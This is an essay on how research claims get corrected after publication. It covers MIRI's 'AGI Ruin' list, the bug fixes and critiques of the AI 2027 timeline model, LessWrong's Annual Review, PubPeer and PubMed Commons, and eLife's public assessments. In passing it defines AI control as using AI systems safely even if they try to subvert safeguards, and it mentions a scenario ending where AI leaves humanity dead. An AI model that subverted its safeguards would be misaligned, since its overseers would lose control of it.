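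MIRI's later version of the list also changes claim 6, which now calls for a "pivotal use" of AGI, while claim 11 still refers to a "pivotal act". The introduction doesn't mention the change. The new wording hardly answers the DeepMind objection, since the use must still be "strong enough to flip the gameboard", but readers who come from the survey may wonder whether the team rated the same claim. A dated note could have explained why MIRI changed the term and whether the meaning had changed.

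In April 2026 a pseudonymous LessWrong writer called lc went through the list again in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, ticking claims that needed little comment and objecting to others. lc still agreed with most of the list but thought that four years of progress had favoured Christiano's predictions over Yudkowsky's. Christiano had expected AI to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects alongside people. One commenter replied that the gap between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's records wasn't huge and that Christiano had made mistakes too.

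lc also rejected claim 8, which the DeepMind team had largely accepted. AI companies spend billions of dollars on training for particular skills, and lc argued that models improve much faster at those skills than at others. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that Yudkowsky never denied this. An AI can be good at chess and nothing else, but one that can do the work needed to prevent a catastrophe will also be good at dangerous things. Krakovna had read the claim much as Habryka did. In the 2023 interview, she said it would be hard to remove an AI's ability to find harmful creative solutions without also removing its general ability to solve problems. lc admitted to having misstated the claim in one reply but still thought it was wrong. Readers of the 2022 survey won't find any of this beside claim 8.

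lc's notes needed correcting as well. Claim 19 is that nobody knows how to train an AI to care about things in the world instead of its own sensory input or reward. A critic said lc had misunderstood it, and lc agreed that the objection attacked a straw man and promised to remove it. The post now has only a remark that something about the argument is irritating but hard to put into words. The critic's comment is still there, and it refers to a conversation with the AI model Claude that readers of the post can no longer find.

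## Corrections to the AI 2027 timeline model

Most of the claims in "AGI Ruin" can't be checked by running a program, but the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, came with code. Critics could therefore show that parts of the code didn't do what its authors intended, and the authors could measure how far some of the mistakes had moved the forecast.

AI 2027 appeared on 3 April 2025 and describes, month by month, how AI might develop. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding and then its research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, a slowdown and a race, and humanity survives only in the slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, were among the five authors. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Part of the scenario's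 appeal was its research supplements, which included a forecast of when the crucial breakthrough would come.

### What the model extrapolates

The model estimates when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions, which drew most of the criticism, extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks and tests which of those tasks AI can complete. An 80 per cent time horizon of one hour means a system succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person an hour.

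The first version of the model starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes and extends it until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set that threshold at ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, set it at a month and a half. The model then adds some months for making the system cheap and fast, and shortens the wait to allow for AI speeding up AI research. It repeats this many times with randomly drawn inputs to get a range of dates. The second version starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and estimates how long the step from a top score to doing real work at a company would take.

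On an exponential curve, every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long. At 4.5 months each, ten doublings take 45 months and raise the horizon from 15 minutes to 256 hours, or about six working weeks. A superexponential curve grows faster than an exponential one. In the superexponential version of the AI 2027 model, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65, so ten doublings take about 29 months.

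The total time for all the doublings is finite, even though there are infinitely many of them. Call the total S:

S = 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + ...

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, multiplying every doubling time by 0.9 gives the same list without its first entry. The total time S therefore satisfies 0.9S = S − 4.5, so S = 45 months. The superexponential curve reaches infinity in the time the exponential curve, which doubles every 4.5 months, takes to double ten times.

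The total is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the one before, instead of 10 per cent less, the total would be 90 months. A small change in a number that nobody has measured well can move the forecast by years. Lifland gave the superexponential curve a weight of 45 per cent.

### Errors and judgements in titotal's critique

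In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model that was almost as long as the original write-up. Lifland checked it for factual errors before publication. He and Kokotajlo accepted some of its points and rejected others, and readers need to distinguish the accepted points from the rejected ones to know what the critique established.

The most consequential error was a bug in how the code calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. AI 2027 estimated that AI was making research about 1.1 times faster in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times faster by the arrival of a superhuman coder. The code put the figure halfway between these points at 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which would have given 1.87. The bug therefore made research accelerate too early in the model. titotal exposed it by running the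 model backwards and getting past values below 1, as if AI had once slowed research down. Fixing the bug moved the model's median arrival date for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

The authors also withdrew an argument for superexponential growth. They had taken the shrinking delay between the main stage of training and a model's release as a sign that progress was speeding up. But this shrinking delay makes public progress look faster than progress inside the companies, so if anything it is evidence against superexponential growth. They apologised for publicising a graph that didn't match a typical run of the model, and agreed that the write-up should have explained that even the "exponential" version accelerates once AI starts helping with research.

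The main dispute was over the superexponential curve itself. AI 2027 gave no equation for it and little reason for the figure of 10 per cent, and originally allowed for no uncertainty in that figure although it varied other inputs. titotal noted that an AI with a time horizon of a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same date, because the total time doesn't depend on the starting point. When a Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026.

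The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't make the forecast less sensitive to the 10 per cent.

Their positive argument is that an AI better than people at every coding task could finish tasks of any length that people can, so its time horizon would be infinite. The horizon could only become infinite in a finite time if it grew faster than exponentially. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish when. Lifland later estimated how hard each doubling of the horizon should be at different lengths, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His estimates suggested that the model's curve was too steep at short horizons compared with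 long ones. He kept the curve because he found no better one that was equally simple.

### From a $500 bounty to a new model

The authors had publicly offered to pay people who found mistakes, and they gave titotal $500. The sum is modest for so much work, but the payment also records that the critic was right about something. Journals have no routine equivalent. However, the authors decide which criticisms deserve payment, so a bounty works better for bugs than for disputes over judgement.

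In his first reply, Lifland promised fixes but wrote that the critique wasn't strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly. He later added an edit in brackets saying he now thought it "plausible" that the resulting changes would move it significantly. He left the original sentence in place, so readers can see both his first view and the revision. The edit is undated but otherwise a good example of a claim-level note.

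The team published a longer reply in December 2025, by which time it had also paid $500 to a second critic, Peter Johnson. With Lifland's inputs, the corrections together moved the time-horizon version's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The bug that titotal found accounts for about a third of the 27-month shift. The team admitted "a few outright errors" but rejected titotal's description of the model as bad, and even said it should have given superexponential growth more weight.

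That month, AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did. The change was largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

The authors' own forecasts always differed from the model's output. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their medians for AGI, which they define there as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

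| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, when the scenario appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025, after the critique | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025, shortly before the new model | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026, after the new model | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributes his July change partly to the corrections. Kokotajlo gave his August figure after a conversation with another researcher, so the critics did not cause all of the changes in the table.

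In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed the direction of the forecasts, moving Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The "automated coder" milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to full automation. The team now gave most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. This is much of what titotal had been arguing, although the update doesn't present it as a concession to critics.

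The latest change was the biggest. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was under 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

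Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts METR's findings as evidence about automating AI research, but argues that they don't show that automated researchers would quickly produce AI that excels at everything else, since this may require data from other fields. In a debate later that month, reported by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20 per cent.

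### What readers of the scenario see

The scenario's front page still has its April 2025 text, with a note dated 22 November 2025 near the top. In the note, the authors write that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". They also link to their latest forecasts.

This note is useful for understanding the title, but it omits the bug, the withdrawn argument and the replacement of the model, so a newcomer can't learn from it whether the research behind the scenario has held up. It is also out of date. Its link to the latest forecasts leads to ones from January 2026, although the menu on the same page includes *AI 2040*, a scenario the team published after its April update. The link is newer than the note's date, so somebody must have updated it once and then stopped.

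Lifland revised the model's write-up in June 2025 without announcing the change, and apologised for not doing so. titotal had written most of the critique about the earlier version and had to link to an archived copy so that readers could find the quoted text. The same problem arises in living reviews when authors replace old claims without explanation.

The team's blog does better. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in February that quantitative measures of progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By July the figure looked more like 75 per cent, according to an update directly below that sentence. The old number is still there, and anyone who reads it is unlikely to miss the new one. But the blog post has far fewer readers than the scenario.

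News of the changes reached newspapers in garbled form. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". According to AI Futures Project, that article and several others compared the team's old most likely year with a newer median or with the new model's output, which made the change look larger than it was. Some also implied that the team had been confident about 2027. The team accepts some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

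### The year in the title

titotal pointed out that 2027 wasn't the median of any of the authors. They answer that it was close to their mode, the single most likely year. The two can differ a lot. Suppose the chance that AGI arrives is 20 per cent for 2027, 15 per cent for each of the next two years, and lower for every year after that. The mode is 2027, but the chance doesn't reach 50 per cent until the end of 2029.

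In the discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the scenario's authors says that most of their modes were around 2027 or 2028. A commenter objects that they wrote the story by asking at each step what was most likely to happen next, which tends to make the whole sequence too fast because delays usually include a few very long ones. Ten steps that each most often take three months but average six would probably take nearly five years in total, rather than the two and a half years you get by adding up the most likely times. If the commenter is right, the scenario is faster than a true mode would be. Lifland has said that it was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about a one in five chance of things going at least that fast.

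In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing the scenario. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, but the team kept the original date. One critic warned that if nothing dramatic happened by 2028, people might dismiss the whole field of AI safety as they had dismissed predictions of a 2012 apocalypse. Lifland called this a "very reasonable concern" and said the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer at the start or taken the time to rewrite the scenario with a later date.

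He also drafted a disclaimer saying that the timeline forecast relied heavily on intuitive judgement, but was slow to add it. One reason he gave was that it might lead people outside his community to think the forecast was useless. This is a bad reason to withhold an accurate warning, as he half admitted when he wrote that his reasoning might be motivated. The same critic doubted that a disclaimer would help, because the citations, statistics and long supplements would still make the work look rigorous.

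That objection applies even more to the title. Someone who hears only the name "AI 2027" learns the year but doesn't see the notes. A retracted paper's title can be labeled as retracted, but by November 2025 millions of people knew this scenario by name from videos and interviews, and editing the website could not reach them all. The authors could have avoided the problem only before publication, when the discrepancy was one year for Kokotajlo and about four for Lifland.

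### Whether a flawed forecast is better than none

titotal's strongest complaint was about use. Physicists take a model seriously if it has a strong theoretical basis or has matched existing data, and this one had neither, yet people were making serious life decisions because of it. titotal wanted them to choose plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid any that would go badly if the forecast was wrong.

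In an essay, a writer who works on AI governance accepted most of the technical criticism but defended acting on the forecast. The writer argued that the people who had changed their plans had mostly saved less or put off having children, which is a tolerable hedge, and that the far larger number who had done nothing were also making a bet, that AI will arrive late. The writer also doubted that any AI policy plan works well whether AGI arrives early or late. Somebody who expects AGI in three years should try to influence the present government, while somebody who expects it in thirty should build expertise first, and a compromise might work badly in both cases.

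This is a good argument for taking early AGI seriously, but it doesn't depend on the model. To justify a hedge, a person only has to think that AGI could plausibly come soon, and there were other grounds for thinking so. Lifland gives the example of deciding whether to go to law school, where a 10 per cent chance of AGI before graduation might not change the decision but a much higher chance would. In a case like that, a model that is off by two years because of bugs can lead to the wrong decision. Saving less also hurts some people more than the essay acknowledges.

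The authors defend the model by arguing that without models people fall back on "vibes", and that a flawed model plus intuition beats intuition alone. Lifland's experience partly supports this. The first model led him to move his forecast earlier, but he distrusted it enough to stay later than its output. His median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the second version gave December 2028, and in August 2026 he still thought his own figure looked better. He could make this adjustment because he knew how much of the model was guesswork. A reader who took it for a straightforward extrapolation of data would have had no reason to do the same. As one commenter put it, a curve that experienced forecasters draw to fit their intuitions is a different kind of evidence from an established trend. So titotal was right that the model could mislead people, but the remedy was to publish it with the guesses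 clearly labelled.

Since then, following forecasts of short timelines has proved more accurate than ignoring them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that forecasters with the best records in geopolitics underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies. Anyone who concluded from titotal's critique that AI would advance slowly would have been wrong, although titotal never claimed that.

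The corrected model has so far been no more accurate than the faulty one. If the authors' November forecast is right, August 2027 will be closer than November 2029, even though the earlier date depended on a bug. To annotate the 2025 forecast accurately, a writer would therefore note that the model gave too little support for 2027 and leave open whether 2027 was the right year.

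## Yearly community review on LessWrong

AI 2027 was famous enough that critics read its code. Most AI safety writing gets no such scrutiny unless somebody organises it. Every winter since 2019, the forum LessWrong has asked its users to review the previous calendar year's posts. LessWrong compares this Annual Review to peer review, but it happens after the initial excitement has passed and flaws have had time to show.

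### From nomination to the final vote

The Review lasts about two months. In the first two weeks, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes, and any post with at least two positive votes goes forward. Over the next four weeks, users write reviews as a special kind of comment on the post. The organisers ask for specifics, such as how a post changed somebody's plans or what misunderstanding it seems to cause. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, which lasts two weeks. The moderators then choose the "Best of LessWrong" for that year, mostly by following the vote.

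Users have 500 points to distribute through a form of quadratic voting, in which each extra unit of influence over the same item uses more points than the last. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45. These figures fit the formula n(n + 1)/2 for a vote of strength n. Somebody with 45 points left can give one post a 9, or give four posts a 4 and five others a 1, for a total strength of 21. The top vote of 9 therefore makes sense only for a post that the voter values far more than the rest.

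One user objected that 500 points is too many, because only very active users can use them all. Ten votes of strength 9 use 450 points, so someone who has read only ten candidate posts would have to give each the top score to use most of the 500. LessWrong also gives more weight to users with more karma, which they earn from other users' upvotes. Both rules favour regulars, who know the posts best but are also more likely to share the assumptions behind them.

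The 2024 Review opened on 1 December 2025, and the results came out in early February 2026.

| Stage | Posts | Share of all 2024 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written in 2024 | 4,826 | 100% |
| Nominated | 671 | 13.9% |
| Reviewed at least once, with a positive vote total | 196 | 4.1% |
| Selected | 50 | 1.0% |

Roughly one post in 25 passed the review stage. The share that received a written review may be slightly higher, since some reviewed posts may have had a vote total of zero or less. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted, 135 of them on six or more posts.

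Coverage of 4 per cent isn't bad for a forum, where many posts hardly matter a year later. The reviews are uneven. One just praises the writing and gives a score. Another is a good claim-level note by a scientist developing iterated meiosis, who judged a post on human enhancement largely accurate for its time but called its claim "we can now do iterated meiosis" premature.

The vote gives one total for the whole post, so it doesn't show how voters judged individual claims, whereas the DeepMind team rated "AGI Ruin" claim by claim. In January 2021, a user posted polls on 26 claims from the 2019 Review, but the standard process doesn't include polls on individual claims.

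The Review of posts from 2025 does not seem to have started as of 5 December 2026. Earlier Reviews all opened between 21 November and 5 December, so this one is not yet late.

### What a reader of the post sees

Authors sometimes use the Review to take back something they wrote. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, argued in a post that one AI project could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals even if AI improved gradually. In January 2021 he published a review of his own post, in which he wrote that one of its key arguments was flawed, advised against selecting the post, and set out an improved version. He also added an edit at the top of the original that mentions the mistake and links to the review, so readers should learn of the problem before they read the argument. The Review's rules don't require such an edit.

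Alex Turner rewrote his post on power-seeking for the same Review in December 2020. He gave his harshest warning about the post in 2023, long after that Review had ended. Each post normally gets only one Review, so when the main problem emerges later, readers depend on the author to add a note.

An author who disagrees with a critic has little reason to add a note about the criticism. LessWrong partly addresses this on its page of past winners, where a critical review with at least ten points of karma can appear beside the post it criticises. For example, a leading post in the 2023 Review was about AI control, which means using AI systems safely even if they try to subvert the safeguards. The winners page highlights an objection to the post by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. People who follow a link straight to the post may have to look for that objection in the comments. Winning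 posts also get artwork on their own pages, so readers can see the site's approval more easily than the criticism.

### Whether the Review catches fashionable mistakes

Some users doubt that the Review exposes bad posts. One proposed an "anti-review" to pick out posts that were widely loved but turned out to be false or badly confused, arguing that the current process includes no attempt to refute anything. Another answered that anyone can find such posts by comparing a year's most upvoted posts with the Review's results, and that leaving a post unreviewed does no harm if everyone already knows it was a fad. Users occasionally nominate a post because they think it is bad and want a retrospective on it.

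That answer would satisfy someone studying the site's history, but it doesn't help a newcomer who opens a single post and sees hundreds of upvotes and no note. A post can also be missing from the results because it was only of passing interest, so its absence doesn't show that anyone found a mistake.

Fashionable posts should have no trouble getting nominated, since two positive votes are enough. Critics are harder to find, and the rules give them a reason to keep quiet. A post needs a review to reach the final vote, so the first person to criticise an unreviewed post helps it qualify. The review also returns the post to the front page, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it. One user suggested letting reviewers mark a review as critical so that it wouldn't count towards qualifying. This would be an easy improvement, though the post would still get the extra attention.

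### Signed comments on PubMed and anonymous ones on PubPeer

Biomedical researchers have tried community annotation on a far larger literature. In 2013 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) opened PubMed Commons, which let researchers comment on papers indexed in PubMed. Commenters had to be authors of an indexed paper and sign their comments. PubMed showed the comments on the paper's own page, which is close to the best place for a note.

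The NIH closed PubMed Commons in early 2018 because too few people used it. NCBI's *PubMed Commons to be Discontinued* (2018) reports comments on 6,000 of 28 million articles, about one in 4,700. Farabough (2021), in *PubMed Commons*, counted 7,629 comments by 1,551 commenters, who most often commented only once. The 20 busiest wrote about 28 per cent of the comments, and some of those were advertising. One person posted the same notice about a search resource on 111 articles.

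In a comment on the NIH's announcement, Mike Tatham of the University of Dundee wrote that scientists might hold back because they judge one another's papers and grant applications. Anyone who signs a criticism therefore risks later retribution, even if it is unconscious. Another reader had only just learned that the service existed. Fear of retribution and lack of awareness probably both kept participation low, but we can't tell from the totals which mattered more.

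PubPeer, a website launched in 2012, accepts both signed and anonymous comments, and *PubMed Commons closure* reports that most are anonymous. PubPeer had about seven times as many comments as PubMed Commons. Jefferson and Doshi (2018), in *RIP PubMed commons*, exaggerate the gap by comparing PubPeer's roughly 54,000 comments with the 6,000 articles on PubMed Commons. "Vigilante Science", an article that set off an argument about anonymous criticism, drew 26 comments on PubMed Commons and 371 on PubPeer.

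PubPeer's moderators limit the abuse that anonymity could encourage by allowing only facts, logic and publicly verifiable information. PubPeer advises commenters against words like "blatant" and "fatal" and warns that speeches about scientific integrity make the moderators "very irritable". Yandell reports in *Concerns Raised Online Linger* that the founders had wanted a place for open discussion of research and were surprised by how many posts reported serious problems. In a later sample of 17,244 papers with comments on PubPeer, 64 per cent had drawn complaints about manipulated images or data, and fewer than 1 per cent had drawn praise.

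### How often journals respond

Commenters had reported errors or misconduct in 14,290 of those papers, and journals had issued a correction, expression of concern or retraction for 21.5 per cent of them. The share was 29 per cent for plagiarism and other abuses of publishing, about 21 per cent each for manipulation and honest errors, and only 4 per cent for disputes over methods or interpretation, which include scientific disagreements. Corrections came about 296 days after the comment, and retractions about 541 days.

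Some complaints don't justify a notice, so a low response rate isn't always the journals' fault. In *The Role of PubPeer Comments in Alerting Editors to Serious Problems*, Wager and Veitch categorised comments on papers in *BMC Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*. They concluded that only nine articles, or 7 per cent, needed action from the journal. Other researchers later reviewed the same classification and thought the number should be 31. The journals had issued five notices.

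PubPeer looks more effective if we start from the retractions. *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026), by the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, examined 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. Bishop expected 10 to 20 per cent to have had a PubPeer comment beforehand, but 58 per cent had. The ten most prolific commenters with stable names or pseudonyms had posted the first comment on 27 per cent of the 800.

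Both results can be true. Most papers with complaints get no notice, but most highly cited papers that journals retract had already received a complaint. Neither result shows that the comments caused the retractions, because an editor may have learned of the same fault another way.

Paul Brookes of the University of Rochester came closer to testing this by comparing two groups of life science papers whose data critics had questioned, one discussed publicly on blogs and the other only in private. Journals corrected or retracted papers in the first group about seven times as often, according to Times Higher Education's *Online exposure ‘leads to higher research paper correction rate’* (2014). Publicity probably accounts for much of such a large difference, though if the blogs covered the clearest cases, that would explain some of it.

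### Who writes notes, and who acts on them

The contrast between the two services suggests that people write more criticism when it can't damage their careers. Many LessWrong users write under pseudonyms, which gives them some of the same protection, though users with well-known pseudonyms still have reputations to lose.

LessWrong's Review also has a deadline, and its organisers ask people to contribute. In the 2024 Review, one user who had been meaning to review a post all season did so a few hours before the stage closed. Another picked a post because an organiser had called for more reviews, "especially critical ones". An open invitation to comment on any of 28 million papers is much easier to put off. LessWrong has offered prizes in several years, and some other projects pay their reviewers.

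Even with these advantages, a few people do much of the work. The organisers of the 2024 Review thanked one reviewer, Vanessa Kosoy, for "holding down the fort". Coverage is therefore fragile and depends on what a few people find interesting, though it can still be very useful if their interests suit the task. On PubMed Commons, the psychiatrist Ben Goldacre commented on 145 articles to correct their clinical trial registration numbers. Some authors thanked him, and one told the journal about the error.

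Goldacre's corrections were easy to act on because they were specific and anyone could check them. The same was true of a complaint described in Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*. A PubPeer commenter found that two articles by the editor of a sports journal cited works that don't exist, two in one article and 16 in the other. The publisher decided to correct both articles.

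Even precise complaints need someone assigned to read them. In January 2026, critics of one article complained that it had still not been retracted more than two months after they emailed PubPeer comments to the editor. Bishop suggests that publishers have an employee check new PubPeer posts every day, which would take about 40 minutes.

Reviewers on LessWrong can't force a correction. If they only complain that a post is overrated, its author has nothing specific to change, but they can make a correction easier by quoting the doubtful sentence and proposing a replacement. For example, changing a few words and adding a date in the enhancement post could resolve the note on iterated meiosis.

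## Reviewers' assessments published beside the paper

Comments on LessWrong and PubPeer appear after publication, when many people have already read the text. Journals get expert criticism earlier, through peer review, but most use it only to decide whether to accept a paper and then keep it private. eLife, a journal of biology and medicine, publishes the criticism beside the paper. The Alignment Journal, a new venue for AI alignment research, plans to publish a summary written by a reviewer.

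### eLife's fixed vocabulary

Since 2023 eLife has made no accept-or-reject decision after review. Its editors, who are all active researchers, choose which submissions to review, and the journal publishes every paper they choose. eLife charges authors $3,750 when their paper is chosen, unless they can't afford it. The first published version contains the paper, the reviews, any reply from the authors, and an "eLife Assessment", a paragraph by the editor and reviewers. If the authors revise the paper, the reviewers update the assessment. The authors decide when to stop revising and publish a final version, even if the reviewers still have doubts.

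The journal still selects papers, but its editors do so before review. In 2025 they sent 35 per cent of submissions to reviewers, and the rest received no public assessment.

Each assessment rates the significance of the findings and the strength of the evidence on separate scales. eLife defines the terms roughly as follows, from highest to lowest.

| Significance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|
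| Landmark: profound, with widespread influence expected | Exceptional: sets new standards for a field |
| Fundamental: substantially advances major questions | Compelling: more rigorous than current best practice |
| Important: matters beyond one subfield | Convincing: sound methods in line with current best practice |
| Valuable: matters within one subfield | Solid: broadly supports the claims, with minor weaknesses |
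| Useful: focused importance and scope | Incomplete: only partly supports the main claims |
| | Inadequate: does not support the main claims |

Editors usually describe the evidence in a whole paper with a single term, but they can use more than one. To illustrate the scheme, eLife gives an invented example in which a new way of measuring the force on chromosomes is "highly compelling" but the theoretical analysis in the same paper is "incomplete". Using separate terms like this is close to annotating individual claims. Editors had used more than one term for evidence in 351 of about 2,400 papers that had reached a final version by the end of 2025, or roughly one in seven.

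Readers may not know how the terms rank. Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical appraisal of eLife's assessment vocabulary*, asked 301 people with graduate degrees to rate hypothetical studies described in these terms. Only 20 per cent gave ratings that put the significance terms in the intended order. Someone who only swapped "important" and "valuable" would fail this test but wouldn't be badly misled. Still, eLife could have avoided the problem by numbering the terms.

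### The Homo naledi burials

*Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi* (Berger, Makhubela and colleagues) argues that a small-brained relative of modern humans buried its dead in a South African cave. Reviewers of the first version, published in 2023, were unconvinced. One wrote that the paper did not meet the field's standards and that the team had tried to support its hypothesis instead of testing it. Another explained that bones still joined together are evidence of burial only if something would otherwise have scattered them. Carnivores hadn't used the chamber, so an unburied body might have looked much the same.

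The team revised the paper extensively, and the final version came out in 2025. According to the assessment published with it, showing that Homo naledi buried its dead "would represent a landmark finding". One reviewer found the evidence convincing, but another considered it incomplete because nobody knows for certain how the bodies got into the chamber. This is a good note because it separates the importance of the claim from the evidence for it, reports both reviewers' views instead of averaging them, and identifies the missing evidence.

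Shorter accounts left out the assessment's careful wording. Hawks (2025), in *Research highlight*, announced that the work "finds acceptance", although eLife had made no decision to accept it. Rodgers and Pattinson, two senior members of eLife's staff, list the paper among the year's "landmark and/or exceptional" articles, without mentioning that the assessment called the finding a landmark only if somebody demonstrated it.

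### What authors do after a poor assessment

Few authors ignore the reviewers, even when publication is guaranteed. Adamson, in *The eLife Model*, compared the first and final assessments of 2,051 papers and found that 3.6 per cent of authors had finalised their papers without revising them. The rating for evidence improved in 44 per cent of papers, stayed the same in 54 per cent and fell in 2 per cent. Of the 41 papers first rated "inadequate", 33 improved and 22 reached "solid" or better. Of the 475 rated "incomplete", 364 improved.

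These figures probably overstate slightly how well the system works. Adamson left out 516 papers that had no final version by the end of 2025, and authors who gave up after a bad assessment would be in that group. The people who rated the revised papers had usually requested the revisions, so they may have been inclined to see an improvement. Adamson also excluded the 351 papers with more than one term for evidence, so the data can't show whether authors fix a particular claim when the assessment singles it out.

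### The lost impact factor

In November 2024 Clarivate, which calculates journals' impact factors from their citations, decided to stop listing eLife in its main science index. Retraction Watch's *eLife won't get an impact factor, says Clarivate* (2024) quotes the company's offer to index only part of the journal, leaving out papers rated "incomplete" or "inadequate". eLife agreed to supply the partial list, although partly indexed journals can't have an impact factor. HKUST Library's *Changes to eLife's Indexing Status* estimates that about 93 per cent of final versions would still qualify.

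Clarivate was reasonably concerned that a paper can look trustworthy just because it is in a respected index. But its rule turns eLife's scale back into a pass mark, and it treats a labelled weak paper worse than an unlabelled one. eLife points out that other journals with impact factors can publish the papers it rates below that mark, and that one already has. The rule also gives eLife's reviewers a reason to call a borderline paper "solid".

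There is no clear sign that they have done so. eLife's March 2026 editorial *Scientific Publishing* reports that the spread of ratings was "remarkably similar" before and after Clarivate's decision. This is consistent with steady standards, but also with papers getting weaker while reviewers became more lenient.

Submissions fell 55 per cent, from 6,396 in 2024 to 2,853 in 2025. The drop was about 80 per cent for China and 75 per cent for Italy, but only 18 per cent for the UK. Rodgers and Pattinson attribute the differences to how heavily each country relies on impact factors to judge researchers. The journal reviewed and published 84 papers a month in 2025, down from 143, and says the number was fairly stable during the year. It is closing its older review process to new submissions and still uses the newer one.

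So a journal can publish its reviewers' doubts about every paper and survive, but eLife already had an established name and rich funders. A new journal might not survive the same loss.

eLife's technology project is also working on a way to attach notes more precisely. In *Modular Science*, eLife Pathways (2026) describes publishing research as linked components, with each claim connected to its own evidence. If authors adopted this, a reviewer could attach a note to one claim without having to describe which claim it was.

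### The Alignment Journal's reviewer abstract

A reviewer abstract is a short public assessment of a paper, printed beside the authors' own abstract. The editor of the Alignment Journal asks one reviewer to write it, and that reviewer can use anything from the review discussion. The instructions suggest 150 to 500 words. The reviewer should summarise the paper, give its strengths, weaknesses, caveats and implications, relate it to earlier work, and help people decide whether to read it. The reviewer should also describe faults explicitly instead of calling something "weak", and avoid an overall verdict.

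Unlike eLife, this journal still accepts or rejects papers after review. The abstract therefore accompanies only accepted papers, where it adds detail to the decision. The journal plans to list papers while they are under review, so people may be able to infer that it rejected one, but they won't learn why.

The authors don't have to endorse the reviewer abstract. If they object to the wording, they can ask the reviewer or editor to change it, and the editor will look for a compromise. If that fails, the authors can withdraw the paper, in which case the journal publishes nothing.

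The right to withdraw protects authors from an unfair note, but it also lets them suppress a fair one. The journal requires nearly every submission to be a preprint already, so if the authors withdraw, the paper stays online and the criticism stays private, which is the worst result for a reader. Losing a publication should deter most authors from withdrawing, but an editor who wants to keep a good paper may still soften a caveat. Authors have less leverage at eLife, because eLife publishes every paper it reviews.

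### The trial at ODYSSEY

The organisers tried reviewer abstracts in 2025 in the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a conference on AI alignment. They offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent, and $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. Papers averaged two and a half reviews, so the total came to about $850 per paper. The organisers had expected conflict between authors and reviewers over the abstracts but found very little.

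The trial's organizers described it before paying the reviewers or asking what they thought of the scheme, so their account can't show whether money improved the reviews. The reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower with later replies, possibly because the payments didn't depend on those replies or because the conference deadline had passed.

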